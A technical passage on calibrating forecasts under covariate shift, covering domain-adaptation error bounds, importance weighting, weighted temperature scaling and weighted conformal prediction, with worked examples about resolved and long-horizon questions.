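- The divergence d measures how different the pools look to classifiers in H. For any two classifiers in H, one can compute how often they disagree in each pool. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the pools in this rate of disagreement.
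- The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor. Each classifier in H has a source error and a target error, and λ is the smallest sum of the two that any of them achieves.

Let h* be the best joint predictor. If h gets a target question wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most d/2 higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on a source question only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

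Suppose a classifier gets 10% of the resolved questions wrong, the divergence is 0.60, and the best joint predictor has a total error of 0.05. Then the target error is at most

0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45.

So the classifier gets at most 45% of the target questions wrong. This is a real guarantee, though barely better than tossing a coin.

Suppose the resolved questions all have horizons of up to one year and the target questions all have forty-year horizons. Let H include the rule "always yes" and the rule "yes if the horizon is under ten years". These two rules agree on every resolved question and disagree on every target question, so the divergence is 2 and d/2 is 1. The bound is at least 1 whatever the other terms are, which makes it uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

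The bound can also be useless when overlap is good. In the original 300-question example, answering yes to everything gives a source error of 0.30. The divergence term is 0.57, which is the difference between the pools in their share of long horizons. No rule based on horizon can do better than a source error of 0.30 and a target error of 0.47, so λ is 0.77. The bound comes to 1.64, even though simple reweighting gives the true target error of 0.47. The bound is so loose because λ includes the randomness of the outcomes, once for each pool. It is much better suited to tasks where a good classifier can be nearly always right, such as recognising objects in photographs, than to forecasting.

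### Why the last term needs target answers

An analyst can compute the source error from the record. They can also estimate the divergence from the features alone by training a classifier to separate the lists, as Ben-David and colleagues do. But λ includes an error on the target, which can't be measured without answers to target questions. More analysis can't replace those answers, because the data are the same in worlds A and B. A rule that fits the record and predicts yes for everything in U makes λ small in world A, but the same rule is wrong on all of U in world B.

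Researchers often assume that λ is small because people can do both tasks well. For example, a person who recognises spam in one inbox will usually recognise it in another. This argument doesn't apply to forty-year forecasts, because nobody has shown that anyone can make them well.

Choosing coarser features does not avoid the problem. Johansson and colleagues prove that simplifying the features never increases the divergence and never decreases λ. An analyst who drops features until the pools look alike may therefore be moving error from a term they can measure to one they cannot. Zhao et al., in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related lower limit on the combined source and target error when the two pools have different frequencies of yes. For example, suppose 30% of source questions and 10% of target questions resolve yes, and the features are so coarse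 that the pools look identical. Any classifier using those features predicts yes equally often in both pools, so its source and target errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

Johansson and colleagues offer a bound that uses the weighted loss on resolved cases where coverage is adequate and the largest possible loss where it is not. For the new list of 1,000 questions, the covered questions contribute 0.16 to the average squared error. Each forty-year question that the predictor put at 70% can have a squared error of at most 0.49, so together they contribute at most 0.20, and the Brier score on the whole list is at most 0.36. Unlike the earlier bound, this one becomes exact when the pools are identical. But if the features are too coarse, it needs an extra term that, like λ, nobody can observe.

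### From squared error to calibration

To limit miscalibration directly, the analyst needs a bound on squared error rather than on wrong answers, because the calibration term is never larger than the Brier score, which is the mean squared error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to general loss functions. They replaced the divergence with a "discrepancy distance", the largest difference between the pools in one predictor's average loss when it is measured against another predictor.

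Park and colleagues bound calibration error on the target more directly. They start from the average squared error on the source, weighted to match the target, and add a penalty for errors in the estimated weights. Their bound requires the density ratio to stay below some limit U, so it applies only to the covered part of the target. The penalty is (1 + U)⁴ times the amount by which the classifier's squared error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. In the original example, U is 2.7 and the multiplier is 187. If the analyst accepts target questions with e(x) as low as 0.05, U is 19 and the multiplier is 160,000, so even a very slight excess error makes the bound useless.

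Even if we knew that the target Brier score in the original example was exactly 0.28, we could conclude only that the ECE is at most 0.53, but the actual ECE is 0.17.

Calibration often gets much worse under a shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes an image classifier that was calibrated on two collections of digits, one from postal mail and one from photographs of house numbers. Its ECE was 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third collection, of handwritten digits.

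### What the impossibility theorems add

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift plus either a small divergence or a small λ is not enough. For each combination, they construct pools that meet both conditions but in which any learning method can fail, however many resolved cases and unlabelled target cases it is given. For some assignment of answers to the target cases, the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of them wrong. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, and adding covariate shift to them gives no further benefit.

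The proof uses two worlds like those above, but one of its examples is more worrying because the pools look alike. The source cases are the odd-numbered points on a line, all with the answer no, and the target cases are the even-numbered points, all with the answer yes. Because the cases alternate, no simple cutoff can separate the pools, and the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both pools and so none can have a different answer in each. Yet a classifier that learned from the source would be wrong on nearly every target case.

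No one expects questions due in an odd number of days to behave differently from those due in an even number, even though the two groups never match on days remaining. Detailed descriptions create the same situation, because almost no two questions match exactly. Covariate shift then places no real restriction on the target unless the analyst also assumes that similar questions have similar chances of a yes. The overlap check relies on this assumption whenever it counts a similar but not identical resolved question as a counterpart. The researchers add that giving every target point a tiny probability in the source would not change their examples. With a record of realistic size, very thin overlap can be as bad as none.

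They also show that reweighting can increase the error. In two of their examples, the available data look the same, but reweighting the source to match the target reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero in one and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. Covariate shift holds only in the first example, so the analyst would need to know whether it holds before deciding to reweight.

Even under stronger assumptions, the amount of data needed can be impractical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total number of cases required can grow without limit as the number of possible feature combinations grows, even when the pools are closely related and a simple rule answers the target perfectly. In some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled target cases, which could help an analyst who has many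 unanswered questions and few resolved ones.

### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tightened the bounds, mostly by using more information. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) starts from a flaw in some older bounds, which include the average difference between the two pools' chances of a yes given x. If x never occurs in the source, the source's chance of a yes at x could be any number, so that average has no definite value.

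They solve this by comparing similar cases instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport to match source cases with target cases so that the total distance between matched cases is small. The target error is then at most the source error plus two terms. One grows with the distance between matched cases and with how sharply the predictor's output can change over that distance. The other grows with the difference in outcomes between matched cases. Chen and Xia trained a model to predict the stability of enzymes in one family and computed the bound for 179 other families. Most of the bounds were just above the actual errors, much tighter than older bounds usually are.

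However, the method needs answers from the target, because it compares outcomes there with outcomes in the source. It also works less well for uncertain events than for enzymes. If matched questions all have a 50% chance of a yes, their outcomes will differ half the time by luck, and the estimated difference will be about 0.5 even though the true difference is zero. Chen and Xia acknowledge this upward bias and note that it is small when the features nearly determine the outcome. An analyst who can get target answers would usually do better to measure calibration on them directly.

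Rosenfeld and Garg's bound on the target error needs no target answers. As *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains, the analyst trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the original model on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The bound is the source error plus the increase in disagreement from source to target, with an allowance for sampling. It assumes that the original model's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, which cannot be checked without the target answers. On the list of 1,000 questions, a critic that can use the horizon could disagree on all 400 forty-year questions, so the bound would count them all as wrong. Forbidding the critic to use the horizon would lower the bound but make the assumption hard to defend.

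*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) gives a guarantee for the case where one subgroup is entirely missing from the source. This guarantee also holds only under stated assumptions about how the pools are related.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction for methods that output a set of likely answers. If the analyst can verify what kind of shift has occurred, such as covariate shift, a method that uses no target answers may be justified. Otherwise, the analyst needs a sample of target cases with answers, because unlabelled cases show how the features have changed but not how the outcomes have.

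## Reweighting the resolved questions to match the target

An analyst with good reason to assume covariate shift can use importance weighting to estimate calibration on the covered part of the target without any target answers. This method counts each resolved question w(x) times instead of once. Kinds of question that are common in the target but rare in the record then count for more, and the weighted record has the same mix of questions as the target.

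### Why the weighted average equals the target average

Weighting by w(x) turned the source's average forecast error into the target's in the discussion of multicalibration. The same step works for any quantity L(x, y) that depends on a question's features and answer, such as the squared error (f(x) − y)². The average of L over the target is

Σ q(x) · P(Y = y | x) · L(x, y),

where the sum runs over all feature values and both answers. Wherever p(x) is above zero, q(x) equals p(x) · w(x), so the sum can also be written as

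Σ p(x) · P(Y = y | x) · w(x) · L(x, y).

This is the average of w(x) · L(x, Y) over the source, which the analyst can estimate from the record. Pampari and Ermon (2020) give this derivation for calibration losses in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. The derivation requires covariate shift, because both lines use the same P(Y = y | x), and coverage, because w(x) has p(x) in its denominator.

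If L is the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the weighted average is the expected frequency of yes. The calculation for the original target in the 300-question example follows.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Weight of each question | 0.15 | 2.7 | |
| Total weight | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Weight of those that came true | 24 | 135 | 159 |

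The weighted frequency is 159/300, or 53%, the same as the figure calculated earlier from the target's mix. With one feature, weighting adds nothing to that simpler calculation. It becomes useful when there are too many combinations of features to tabulate and the analyst has to estimate w(x) with a classifier.

### From a classifier to a new calibration curve

The procedure starts from the covered target questions, those that passed the overlap check.

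1. Train a classifier to tell resolved questions from covered target questions, giving each list half of the total weight. Use it to estimate e(x), the probability of coming from the resolved list, for resolved questions held back from training.
2. Convert each estimate to a weight, w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x). If the lists did not have equal total weight in training, also multiply by the number of resolved questions and divide by the number of target questions.
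3. Redraw the calibration curve. In each bin, replace the average forecast and the frequency of yes with weighted averages, and let the bin count in proportion to its total weight.
4. Refit the correction to the forecasts, multiplying each question's loss by its weight.

In the example, step 3 moves the curve's single point from 70% to 53% and raises the ECE from zero to 17 points.

The classifier itself has to be well calibrated, because step 2 uses its probabilities and not just its ranking of the questions. When e(x) is low, a small error can change the weight a lot. If e(x) is really 0.05 but the classifier outputs 0.02, the weight rises from 19 to 49. Park and colleagues therefore recalibrate the classifier before converting its output.

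### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, which is why the 300-question example needs about 2.4 times as many resolved questions as it would without a shift. The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of questions. In the words of *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026), roughly, it is the number of balanced observations whose plain average would vary as much as the weighted average does. The usual formula is

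n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example, the weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to 733.5, so the effective sample size is 90,000/733.5, or about 123. The 200 short-horizon questions now contribute almost nothing, and the 95% margin of error grows from about 5 points for the original 70% to about 9 points for the weighted 53%.

### Weighted temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to refit forecasts. It converts a probability f to log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), divides by a positive number T called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. Temperatures above 1 pull forecasts towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0% or 100%. The usual method picks the T that minimizes log loss on the resolved questions, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. The importance-weighted version picks the T that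 minimizes the weighted loss.

On the record of 300, ordinary temperature scaling leaves T at 1 because the forecasts already look perfectly calibrated. The weighted version gives T ≈ 7, which lowers a 70% forecast to 53%. The same temperature would raise a 10% forecast to 42%, so the analyst should fit T on resolved questions from every forecast level, not only those at 70%.

Temperature scaling cannot move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. If only 35% of the target questions came true, it could at best bring a forecast of 70% very close to 50%. Platt scaling is more flexible because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The analyst can fit it with weights in the same way.

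### Three methods from 2020

Three papers from 2020 developed importance-weighted calibration for neural networks: one by Park and colleagues, one by Pampari and Ermon, and *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* by Wang, Long and colleagues, whose method is called TransCal. All three estimate the weights with a classifier, but they differ in what they minimise and how they handle very large weights.

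| | Park and colleagues | Pampari and Ermon | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises | Weighted squared error | Weighted log loss | Weighted ECE |
| Adjusts forecasts by | Temperature scaling | Platt or temperature scaling | Temperature scaling |
| Controls large weights by | Training features on which the pools look alike | Using such features and normalising the weights | Shrinking the weights and correcting for chance |
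| Tested on | Digits, office objects | Altered mixes of photographs, digits, household and office objects | Six datasets, including product reviews |

Park and colleagues found that weighting worked best for a classifier trained on one set of handwritten digits and used on another. Its calibration error on the target was 42% at first, 37% after ordinary temperature scaling and 8% after the weighted version. But for a classifier trained on handwritten digits and used on photographs of house numbers, the error was 25% with weighting and 10% with ordinary temperature scaling. For one trained on photographs of office objects taken with a good camera and used on images from Amazon's website, both versions raised the error from 35% to 66%. Training new features brought the error down to 21%, with or without weights.

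The weights stay small when the features are distributed similarly in both pools, but Johansson and colleagues showed that simplifying the features can move the error into a term that nobody can measure. For forecasting questions, features chosen to make the pools look alike might leave out the horizon because it separates the pools so well.

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with the correct weights. They built pairs of image collections from two kinds of object, mixed 1:4 in one collection and 4:1 in the other. Weighted temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 13.4% to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% they got with target answers. This was an easy test because each image's weight depended on which object it showed, which the classifier also had to predict. The equivalent in forecasting would be knowing how many target questions will resolve yes.

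With estimated weights, weighted temperature scaling had a lower error than ordinary temperature scaling on six of 12 transfers between styles of image, such as from clip art to product photographs, and a higher error on the other six. When Pampari and Ermon added enough noise to correct weights, the weighted correction was worse than no correction.

Wang and colleagues minimise ECE rather than squared error because squared error mixes calibration with accuracy. To limit large weights, they raise each one to a power between 0 and 1. They then adjust for chance variation in the sample using control variates, which are quantities whose true average is known. For example, the weights should average 1. If they average 1.1 in a sample, and high weights tend to go with high errors, the estimated error is probably too high, so the method lowers it. A second adjustment uses the predictor's accuracy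 on the source, which should equal its average confidence if it is calibrated there.

Across nine transfers between image styles, TransCal reduced the average calibration error from 26.8% to 13.5%. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 16.8%, Park and colleagues' method to 19.8%, and temperature scaling that used the target answers to 6.2%. On product reviews, TransCal's error was 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary temperature scaling.

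TransCal chooses the power and the temperature together to minimize the estimated calibration error. I don't think this is a safe way to choose the power for a forecasting record. In the 300-question example, a power of 0 with T = 1 gives an estimated error of zero, and so does a power of 1 with T ≈ 7. The method therefore ranks them equally, even though the first ignores the shift completely.

### Tests on language models and foundation models

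More recent work gives weighting a smaller role. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested weighting on language-model judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted corrections on one kind of task, such as school mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarising conversations.

The weighting worked on an artificial shift designed to make weighting necessary. Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324 without weights, 0.256 with estimated weights and 0.257 with the true ones. On 448 transfers between real tasks, however, the average Brier score was 0.362 both with and without weights.

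The reason was a lack of overlap. The classifier, which used word counts from the questions, typically separated the two tasks perfectly. It therefore gave every source question a near-certain probability of coming from the source, which made all the weights tiny and nearly equal. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest to average one, the typical effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. An analyst who looked only at that number would have thought the weights were excellent. Features other than word counts might have shown more overlap, but Afrin and Shihab make no claim about them.

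A few answers from the target task helped more than reweighting. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 target answers lowered the Brier score by 0.171 on average and made it worse in 9% of transfers, while weighted Platt scaling lowered it by 0.052 and made it worse in 34%. Much of that difference comes from the choice of temperature scaling, which lowered the score by 0.147 even when fitted on the source without weights. Still, collecting 16 target answers may be practical even when each takes a lot of time or money.

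Transferred corrections also helped better judges less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study, Platt scaling fitted on the source worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Sonnet 4.5 is only one model, and no longer a recent one, but the four mid-sized judges showed the same pattern.

Studies of image classifiers suggest the same. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that existing calibration methods for targets without answers often fail when the pools differ greatly. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts. They did not test importance weighting, but found that other methods designed for shifts were not necessarily better than simple ones. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large models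 trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, so the choice of predictor may matter more than the correction.

Foundation models can also help estimate the weights. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) uses models that match images with text to estimate density ratios. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that ratios were hard to learn when the pools were far apart. Moving from one pool to the other through a series of intermediate mixtures helped, as did comparing the model's scores instead of the raw inputs. Comparing scores is risky for forecasts. All 300 questions were at 70%, so an analyst who used the stated probability as the only feature would give each one a weight of one.

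Some researchers avoid weights. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, ask a language model whether its answer is correct and train its stated confidence to match the probability it gives to "True". This cut the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78% without using any answers from the target. The method depends on the model being better at judging answers than at stating confidence, which may not be true for events that have not happened yet. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts one model using another that is approximately calibrated. To apply this to target questions, the analyst would first have to show that the second model is calibrated on them, which is the original problem.

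### Limiting large weights

Analysts often limit large weights by clipping, which replaces any weight above a cap with the cap, or by flattening, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Both make the estimate steadier but correct less of the shift.

| Weights in the 300-question example | Estimated frequency | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None (power 0) | 70% | 300 |
| Square root (power 0.5) | 60% | 195 |
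| Capped at 1 | 57% | 162 |
| Full (power 1) | 53% | 123 |

The correct answer is 53%, so the estimates with larger effective sample sizes in the table are the less accurate ones. In a real record, the full weights would be noisy too, and a moderate cap might reduce the total error. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that, for one family of regression methods, a well-chosen cap can make the fit improve faster as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues object that the right cap varies by task and is hard to set in advance.

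Very small weights need no such treatment. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that resolved questions with weights below a small number δ represent at most a share δ of the target, so dropping questions with weights below 0.05 loses at most 5% of the target.

### When a correction needs no weights

Weighting is unnecessary when the correction is flexible enough to be right for every kind of question. Statisticians call such a model well specified. In the example, a correction that sets a separate probability for each horizon is well specified, and it gives 80% and 50% with or without weights. Weighting gives every long-horizon question the same weight, so it cannot change the share of them that came true. A correction that gives every 70% forecast the same new probability is misspecified. That probability falls between 50% and 80%, and the weights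 determine where.

Shimodaira showed this in 2000 for models with a fixed number of parameters, and Gogolashvili and colleagues extended it to kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible kind of model. With the correct weights, a misspecified model converges to the best approximation for the target rather than the best one for the source. Flexible models seem to need weights less because they are closer to being well specified. But even with a perfect correction, the analyst needs to know the target's mix of questions to estimate the average Brier score on the target.

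The analyst rarely knows whether the model used for the correction is well specified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, suggest fitting a linear model with the weights raised to each of several powers, for instance 0 (no weighting), 0.1 and so on up to 1 (full weighting), and averaging the results. They set each fit's share of the average by balancing its distance from the fully weighted fit against a penalty for instability. They prove that when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the average does about as well as the best possible combination of the fits. When the model is well specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the average towards no weighting.

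They tested this on US birth records, using 50 to 200 records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. Averaging had the smallest error at every sample size. Full weighting did worse than no weighting every time, and capping the weights barely helped. However, the method is not ready for forecasts because it covers only linear models with squared error. It also assumes that outcomes are equally noisy for all cases, but yes/no outcomes are noisiest when the chance of a yes is near 50%.

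### Signs that the weights have failed

Afrin and Shihab list four explanations for a failed correction: questions with the same features have different chances of a yes in different pools, the pools do not overlap, the weights are wrong, or there is too little data. The first cannot be detected from the record, but there are often signs of the others.

- *A few questions carry most of the weight.* In the earlier case of a kind of question that makes up 40% of the target but 1% of the record, three of the 300 resolved questions would have a weight of 40 each, and changing one answer would move the estimated frequency by 13 points.
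- *The result depends on the classifier.* Park and colleagues trained theirs ten times on the same data, and the weights of individual images varied greatly between runs. An analyst should try several kinds of classifier and report the range of estimates.
- *The weights do not average one.* The average of w(x) over the record is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x), which is one if the record covers the whole target. The analyst has to check this before rescaling, because rescaled weights average one by construction.
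- *The weighted record does not resemble the target.* In the example, long-horizon questions should carry 90% of the weight. Setting every weight to one would pass the other three checks, but it would leave long horizons with only 33%.

A high effective sample size is not evidence that the weights are right. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports simulations in which the overlap between a trial and its target population gradually weakened. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 for the better weights, but only from 899 to 644 for weights from a simple logistic model. The logistic weights kept a larger effective sample size because the model missed much of the shift, and their bias was four to seven times larger.

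### Question types that get no weight

Weights apply only to resolved questions, so reweighting cannot represent a type that has none. Suppose the analyst skips the overlap check and weights the record to match the whole list of 1,000 target questions, of which 10% have short horizons, 50% have long horizons and 40% have forty-year horizons. The correct weights are 0.15 for short horizons and 1.5 for long ones. Across the 300 resolved questions, the weights add up to 180 and average 0.6, which is the share of target questions whose type appears in the record.

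Most software then rescales the weights to average one, making them 0.25 and 2.5. The estimated frequency is 55%, the figure for the 600 covered questions, but it now looks like an estimate for all 1,000. The effective sample size is 141, higher than the 123 for the original target, which the record covered completely. So the diagnostics look better even though the estimate leaves out 400 questions.

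A method that tries to match the whole target may fail more visibly. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes a method that sets weights so that the average features of the two pools agree. When it had to match target cases with no counterparts in the other pool, the weights became extreme and the effective sample size collapsed. Leaving those cases out restored the effective sample size. On a forecasting record, such a method would put as much weight as it could on the resolved questions with the longest horizons, so a few one-year questions might represent all the forty-year ones.

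## Producing prediction intervals that remain valid under the shift

A reweighted average does not show which target questions it leaves out. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles each target question separately. Its weighted version can return an infinitely wide interval for a question that the record does not cover. The method is easiest to explain for questions with numerical answers, such as next year's inflation rate.

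### From past errors to an interval

Suppose a predictor has forecast a single number for each of 300 questions that have since resolved. The analyst wants an interval with a 90% chance of containing the answer to a new question. The simplest version of conformal prediction, called split conformal prediction, produces one in three steps.

1. For each resolved question, compute a score that measures how wrong the forecast was, such as the absolute difference between forecast and answer. None of these answers may have gone into training the predictor.
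2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (300 + 1), rounded up, which is the 271st.
3. Add that score to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 271st score is 12 and the new forecast is 40, the interval runs from 28 to 52.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 301 questions (the 300 and the new one) is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 301, so the chance that it is among the 271 smallest is 271/301, or just over 90%. This is true however bad the predictor is. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a poor predictor gets wide intervals.

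The extra 1 in step 2 stands for the new question, whose error is unknown. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that leaving it out lowers coverage. With ten resolved questions, the analyst would use the ninth score, which gives 82% coverage (9/11), instead of the tenth, which gives 91%. With eight or fewer resolved questions, even the largest past error is too small to give 90% coverage, so the interval has to be infinite.

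### Why selection by resolvability breaks the guarantee

Resolved questions and target questions are not exchangeable if they differ in something that affects the size of the errors. Suppose the 300 numerical questions have the same mix of horizons as in the main example, 200 short and 100 long. Errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on the short ones and between 0 and 30 on the long ones. The method then gives intervals of about ±21, which contain the answer for all the short-horizon questions and 70% of the long-horizon ones, or 90% of all 300. But if 90% of the target questions have long horizons, the same intervals contain the answer for only 73% of them.

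Exchangeability can also fail when the mix of questions stays the same. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted how long jet engines would last. Their target was 95% coverage. Coverage on new engines was 90% when they trained the model and computed the scores on different readings from the same engines, and 96% when they used each engine's readings for only one of those steps. Similarly, an analyst who has fitted a correction to some questions about an election should not compute scores on other questions about that election.

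### Adding weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to a known change in the mix of questions, using the same density ratio w(x) as reweighting.

1. Compute the score of each resolved question as before.
2. Find the weight w(x_i) of each resolved question and the weight w(x) of the new one.
3. Divide each weight by the total, so that resolved question i gets the share p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)) and the new question gets p_∞ = w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)).
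4. Place each p_i at that question's score. Place p_∞ at infinity, as if the new forecast were going to be infinitely wrong.
5. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until they reach 90%. The score at that point is the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval. If the finite scores never reach 90%, the interval is infinite.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary method. In the example, the weighting widens the intervals from ±21 to about ±27, which restores coverage to 90%.

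The theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage on the target under three conditions. Covariate shift must hold. The weights must be correct up to a common factor, which cancels in step 3. The target's feature distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the source's, so any set of feature values with zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) shows that the analyst can drop the last condition by giving an infinite interval to every question with an infinite weight. These intervals are useless in practice, but they always contain the answer, so the guarantee still holds.

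Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift by resampling the test measurements so that some kinds became more common.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated with a classifier | 91.0% |

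Coverage varied more between splits for weighted intervals under the shift than for intervals without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. The experiment did not test poor overlap between the shifted data and the rest, because both came from the same pool of measurements.

### What happens near the edge of the support

Suppose the weights of the resolved questions sum to 300. The interval for a new question is infinite if p_∞ is more than 10%, which happens when

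w(x) / (300 + w(x)) > 0.1, or w(x) > 33.3.

The intervals widen before that point. At a weight of 20, the shares add up to 90% only once they include scores that hold 96% of the record's weight. At a weight of 33, they must include scores that hold 99.9% of it, so the width depends on the one or two largest errors in the record.

A weight of 33.3 corresponds to an e(x) of about 0.03, so this calculation suggests a minimum e(x) for the overlap check, which otherwise relies on judgement. The weight limit depends on the size of the record and the coverage wanted. It rises to 333 if the weights sum to 3,000, and falls to about 16 if they sum to the original 300 and the coverage is 95%.

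Of the 1,000 questions on the list, the 600 covered ones get finite intervals and the 400 with forty-year horizons get infinite ones. An analyst can therefore see which questions the record provides no information about, but could not see this from the weighted estimate of 55%.

This works only if the estimated weights are large where they should be. If the classifier underestimates the weight of a forty-year question, that question will get an ordinary-looking interval with no guarantee. Infinite weights also cause numerical problems, which tempts analysts to limit them. Tibshirani and colleagues kept one classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 because about 2% of cases would otherwise have had infinite weights. If the two lists count equally, that limits any weight to 99. A question with that weight would still get an infinite interval when the other weights sum to 300, but not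 when they sum to 1,000, so with a larger record the same limit would remove the warning that an infinite interval provides.

### A test under increasingly severe shifts

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of making 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. Weighting helped under a mild shift with good overlap. On the six datasets that allowed a comparison, the weighted intervals covered 95% of the cases for which they were finite, and 92% in the worst subgroup, compared with 91% and 83% for the unweighted intervals.

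Under a severe shift, the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval averaged only 40% to 75% coverage. The weighted method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% on the five datasets where the target lay entirely outside the range of the source. In one of these five, the task was to predict the strength of concrete more than 28 days old from tests on younger concrete. The weighted method gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the answer. The true weights were infinite, so each finite interval came from a weight that was too small.

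Under the theorem, an infinite interval counts as a success. When 97% of intervals are infinite, overall coverage exceeds 95% even if every finite interval is wrong. Anyone reporting such a method's coverage should also report how often its intervals were infinite and the coverage of the finite ones.

More accurate weights would not necessarily reduce abstention. Under the mild shift, the method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. The main cause of abstention was a small effective sample size. On the four datasets where that size was above 120, the method abstained on at most 1% of cases.

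The method also cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on the features. In one dataset, winter weather and a sensor's ageing changed the relation between its readings and the true level of carbon monoxide, but the readings stayed within the familiar range. The method still gave finite intervals for 32% of cases, and 95% of these contained the true level, although the theorem did not guarantee it.

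### Limits of the guarantee

The 90% coverage is an average over target questions. In the numerical example, the weighted intervals contain the answer for every short-horizon question but for only 89% of long-horizon ones, and coverage could be much lower for a rarer group. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) cites proofs that when features vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage for each individual case without further assumptions must produce uninformative intervals.

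The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the records the analyst might have collected. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) points out that even without a shift, the achieved coverage is below the target for about half of all large records. Weighting usually makes the achieved coverage vary more. An analyst can allow for this by aiming for a higher coverage, but that takes a lot of data. If no weight exceeds 4 and the analyst wants to be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 95%, one of the paper's bounds gives a usable interval only with about 1,100 or more resolved questions.

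Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee further. Lei and Candès prove that coverage falls short of its target by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. In the example, the correct weights are 0.15 and 2.7. An analyst who thought that 80% of target questions had long horizons, rather than the true 90%, would use 0.3 and 2.4. Half the average error is then 0.10, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. The actual coverage would be about 89%, but the analyst could not know that without the correct weights.

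*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) proposes learning weights that cannot exceed a chosen cap, then raising the coverage target to make up for what the cap removes. The amount removed is easy to estimate. Correct weights average 1 over the source, so it is 1 minus the average capped weight. With a cap of 2.5 in the example, the average is 0.93, so an analyst who wants 90% coverage should aim for about 97%. On the list of 1,000 questions, the weights average at most 0.6, so the analyst would have to aim for at least 130%, which is impossible. The analyst can therefore detect the gap with this method too.

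### Yes-or-no questions

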